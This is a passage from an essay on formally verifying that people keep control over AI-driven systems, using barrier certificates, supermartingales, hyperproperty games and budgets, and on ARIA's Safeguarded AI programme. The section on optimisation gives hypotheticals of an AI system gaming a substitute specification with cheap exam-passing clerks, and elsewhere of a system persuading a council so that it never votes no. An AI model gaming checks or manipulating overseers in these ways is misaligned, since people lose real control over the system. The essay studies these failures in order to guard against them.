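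A *barrier certificate* serves the same purpose, using a function B that assigns a number to each state. B is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every forbidden state, and no step takes it from 0 or below to above 0. For the office, B could be 6 minus the number of clerks. Barrier certificates are useful for systems like power grids, whose states vary continuously and so cannot be listed.

There is a version for random systems, too. Suppose the number of clerks n rises by one with probability 2/3 each year and otherwise falls by one. Let B(n) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻², which is 1 when only two clerks are left. The average of B after one step equals its present value:

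2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻³ = (1/2)ⁿ⁻².

If the average of a non-negative function never rises (a *supermartingale*), the probability that the function ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. An office that starts with 12 clerks therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever falling to two. We only need to check one step to prove this bound, which holds for all time.

Programs that approximate the kernel by dividing a continuous state space into a grid may include unsafe states in it, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), whose own method is conservative at any grid size. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise viable regions from recorded data, but a verifier would still have to check a region found this way.

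If the office always has at least six clerks, the council can always go back to processing claims by hand. But a town with two clerks and a dependable agreement to borrow ten from its neighbours fails this condition, even though it could also go back.

### An override that always works

The night tram example shows how to move from an exact property to one that is easier to check. "Influence everywhere" requires that, if calm months keep returning in a trace, every point of that trace has an alternative with the same storms but a different service.

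Let v mean that the council votes for night trams this month, and let e and o again stand for storms and running trams. Storms are the only outside factor. Two simpler conditions are together sufficient:

- **Obedience:** G (¬e → (o ↔ v)). In every calm month, the trams run exactly when the council votes for them.
- **Free votes:** AG (EX ¬e → (EX (¬e ∧ v) ∧ EX (¬e ∧ ¬v))). Whenever next month may be calm, the council could vote either way in it.

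If calm months keep returning on a trace, another calm month follows any point on it. The free votes condition guarantees an alternative that copies the trace until just before that month and then reverses the council's vote. The obedience condition guarantees that the alternative's service differs. The storms have been the same throughout, so "influence everywhere" holds.

A verifier can check both conditions by looking at each reachable state and its next steps, which takes polynomial time when the model lists its states. It does not need to search for an alternative trace, because the proof supplies a rule that always produces one.

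One harmless system waits for confirmation. In calm months, its trams follow the last vote that the council repeated two months in a row. The council can still decide the service from any point onwards by voting the same way each month, so "influence everywhere" holds. But the system violates obedience whenever the council changes its mind. The substitute therefore rules out this system, even though Heitzig and Potham found that asking for one confirmation can increase people's power.

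The persuasive tram system satisfies obedience but not free votes, because its council never votes no. As with the treasurer's vetoes, engineers need evidence that people can carry out the override, even after the AI system has talked to them.

### Finding the alternative by playing a game

When engineers don't know a rule that produces the alternative trace, a program can look for one by solving a game in which a challenger builds π step by step and a responder builds a matching π′. A winning strategy for the responder is such a rule. Solving the game takes polynomial time in the number of combined states, as Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) explain in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*.

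The method is incomplete because the responder cannot see the future. Suppose the council must order buses or trams one month ahead and wants buses in exactly the stormy months:

∀π. ∃π′. G (bus_π′ ↔ X storm_π)

This is true if the council can order anything, because for each sequence of storms there is a sequence of orders that suits it. But the responder loses the game, because whatever she orders, the challenger can then choose the opposite weather.

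A *prophecy* solves this by giving the responder one bit at each step, which indicates whether the rest of π belongs to some fixed set of futures. "Next month is stormy" is enough here. The challenger announces the bit, and he gains nothing by lying because the responder wins automatically if the announcement turns out to be false.

Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that finitely many prophecies are enough for the responder to win whenever a formula of this kind is true and the system has finitely many states. Their construction is simplest when the condition on the two traces is a safety property. An automaton tracks the condition, and there is one prophecy for each pair of an automaton state and a system state. The prophecy is true exactly when some partner starting from that system state could still match the rest of π. The responder then moves to any state whose prophecy is true.

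If she only has to predict the weather correctly infinitely often, avoiding hopeless positions is not enough. Every wrong guess leaves time for a correct one later, so she could put off being right forever without reaching such a position. The prophecies must therefore identify the move that leads to the next correct prediction soonest.

The construction takes a lot of computation. The prototype, HyPro, checked programs with up to 512 states in under half a minute when it needed no prophecies. When it did need them, the largest example had 20 states, and one system with only four states took 14.5 seconds. No example needed more than three prophecies, although the construction produced up to 42, so a better way of choosing them could greatly reduce the computation. Alternatively, a person can supply the responder's strategy. The verifier then only has to check a trace property, which is practical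 for larger systems.

The game's incompleteness is partly an advantage when checking for human control. The bus formula is true because suitable orders exist, but a council that cannot predict storms has no way to find them. Adding the prophecy makes the proof succeed but gives the council no more control. A specification of what people can achieve should therefore allow only prophecies that match information they will have, such as a reliable weather forecast. But without any prophecies, the method wrongly rejects towns where people do have such a forecast.

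### Guarantees that expire

Engineers can also prove that people keep control for the next year, and renew the proof annually. Fixing the horizon bounds the search and means the model needs no loops. But someone has to choose the length. HyperLTL can express a deadline of 12 months, but Finkbeiner notes that it cannot express that some common deadline exists for all traces. A one-year deadline for recovery rules out a system over which people could reliably regain control in 18 months.

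A renewal check can fail too late to help. Suppose the benefits office gets a certificate if it is sure to have at least three trained clerks both now and a year from now. An office with four clerks passes. A year later it may have three, and the renewal fails because the office can't be sure of keeping all three for another year, but by then the state is unrecoverable.

The certificate should therefore also require that the period end in a state that allows renewal, which here means having at least six clerks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a similar rule, under which a learned controller may act as long as a backup controller could, with high probability, return the system to a region where the backup can keep it safe. The paper simulates a cart balancing a pole from two starting points outside this region but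 within the safety limits. The backup returns the system to the region from one starting point, but from the other the system leaves the limits. For human control, the backup would consist of people and procedures that can take over.

Even if every renewal succeeds, people can lose influence slowly, just as they could when statisticians reset the index of human influence every ten years. If each certificate allows the index to fall 5 per cent from its level at the last renewal, it may be at 0.49 after 14 renewals.

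### Budgets for cumulative change

A budget for falls in the index prevents this kind of drift if nobody refills it. A counter adds up every fall, in hundredths, and never goes down. If the counter must stay at or below 30, the index can never be more than 0.30 below its starting value, however slowly it falls. This limit is an invariant of the model with the counter added as a variable. The counter needs 32 values, 0 to 30 and one for "exceeded", so adding it multiplies the number of states by at most 32.

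The budget rejects some systems that cause people no lasting loss. If the index falls by 0.01 every winter and recovers every summer, the counter exceeds 30 in the 31st winter. The limit on how far the index may fall below its highest value so far would allow this. But that limit also lets gains cancel losses, so people might lose influence over the police and gain some over television programmes. The counter never falls, so it does not let the gain make up for the loss.

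Neither limit prevents lock-in, because a step scored at 0.01 can permanently close off a future. The budget for irreversible steps could be zero. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proves a related theorem. In its model, an AI system's decision-making power stays below a human threshold if irreversible actions, the release of critical resources and any expansion of the system all require human approval. A monitor could check for these approvals one action at a time.

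These rules would also stop a firefighting system from felling trees to contain a wildfire while no official was awake to approve it. They leave two large gaps, because gradual disempowerment may consist entirely of steps that people could reverse one by one, and officials may approve whatever the system proposes. According to the paper, the theorem does not show that AI systems become harmless.

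### How optimisation can defeat a substitute

If a substitute condition implies the exact property in the world model, no policy can satisfy the substitute and violate the exact property in that model, however hard an AI system optimises. The danger comes from differences between the model and the world. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system meet people's needs. Proving that a system satisfies the substitute is verification, so it does not show that the substitute or the system meets those needs.

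Suppose the benefits system earns a reward for cutting costs, subject to the condition that there are always six trained clerks. In the model, clerks count as trained if they pass an annual exam. The cheapest policy might be to keep six people who pass the exam but never handle a difficult claim. This would satisfy the invariant even though the clerks could not run the office.

Such policies may be rare among those that satisfy the condition. If one in 1,000 exploits the exam and saves slightly more money than the rest, a random choice picks it 0.1 per cent of the time, but an optimiser that compares all of them picks it every time. Evidence that exam results predicted real ability in ordinary offices is therefore weak evidence that they will do so in an office that an AI system has optimised.

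Dalrymple and colleagues' ceiling on a specification's score does not solve this. It removes any reason to push the number of clerks above six, but the system still has a reason to make each clerk as cheap as possible. Budgets have the same weakness, since a system may use its whole allowance wherever that benefits it. Oberman's adviser, for example, can do damage while staying exactly at the cap on reliance.

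Engineers can make the measurement harder to exploit. For example, the council could switch the system off on unannounced days and count how many claims the clerks process correctly. This measures the ability the council wants to keep, rather than an exam result that used to correlate with it. The test still covers only the kinds of claims that arrive on those days.

### What projects have specified and verified

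Dalrymple's proposal led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He put more effort into the tools for modelling and proof instead. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

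In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann makes cybersecurity the first application and writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

The planned methods include several of the substitutes above. Ammann lists barrier functions and supermartingales among the certificates, and describes systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project led by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

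One planned kind of specification goes beyond trace properties by limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. This compares two policies, but it sets an upper limit on harm, whereas retained control requires a lower limit on people's influence. Ammann also asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the channels that keep those institutions aligned with their interests. She treats this as a question for social science and institutional design and gives no formal specification for it. The thesis sets out aims and does not report completed proofs.

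Work on AI agents has mostly produced specifications of familiar kinds. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties of systems in which one agent divides a task among others. For example, every request must eventually get a response, and a financial agent must not invest before another agent has calculated the risk, both of which are trace properties. The paper lists models and properties as its contributions, not proofs about a deployed system.

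The best evidence that verification can protect real systems comes from ordinary software. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers failed to break formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The tests included a crewed helicopter. By 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues had also proved that seL4 can enforce a form of noninterference, so large proofs about real software can cover properties of sets of traces as well as of single traces. But their proof shows that some parts of a system cannot influence others. Retained influence requires a proof that an alternative exists, and such proofs have so far succeeded mainly on small benchmark programs.
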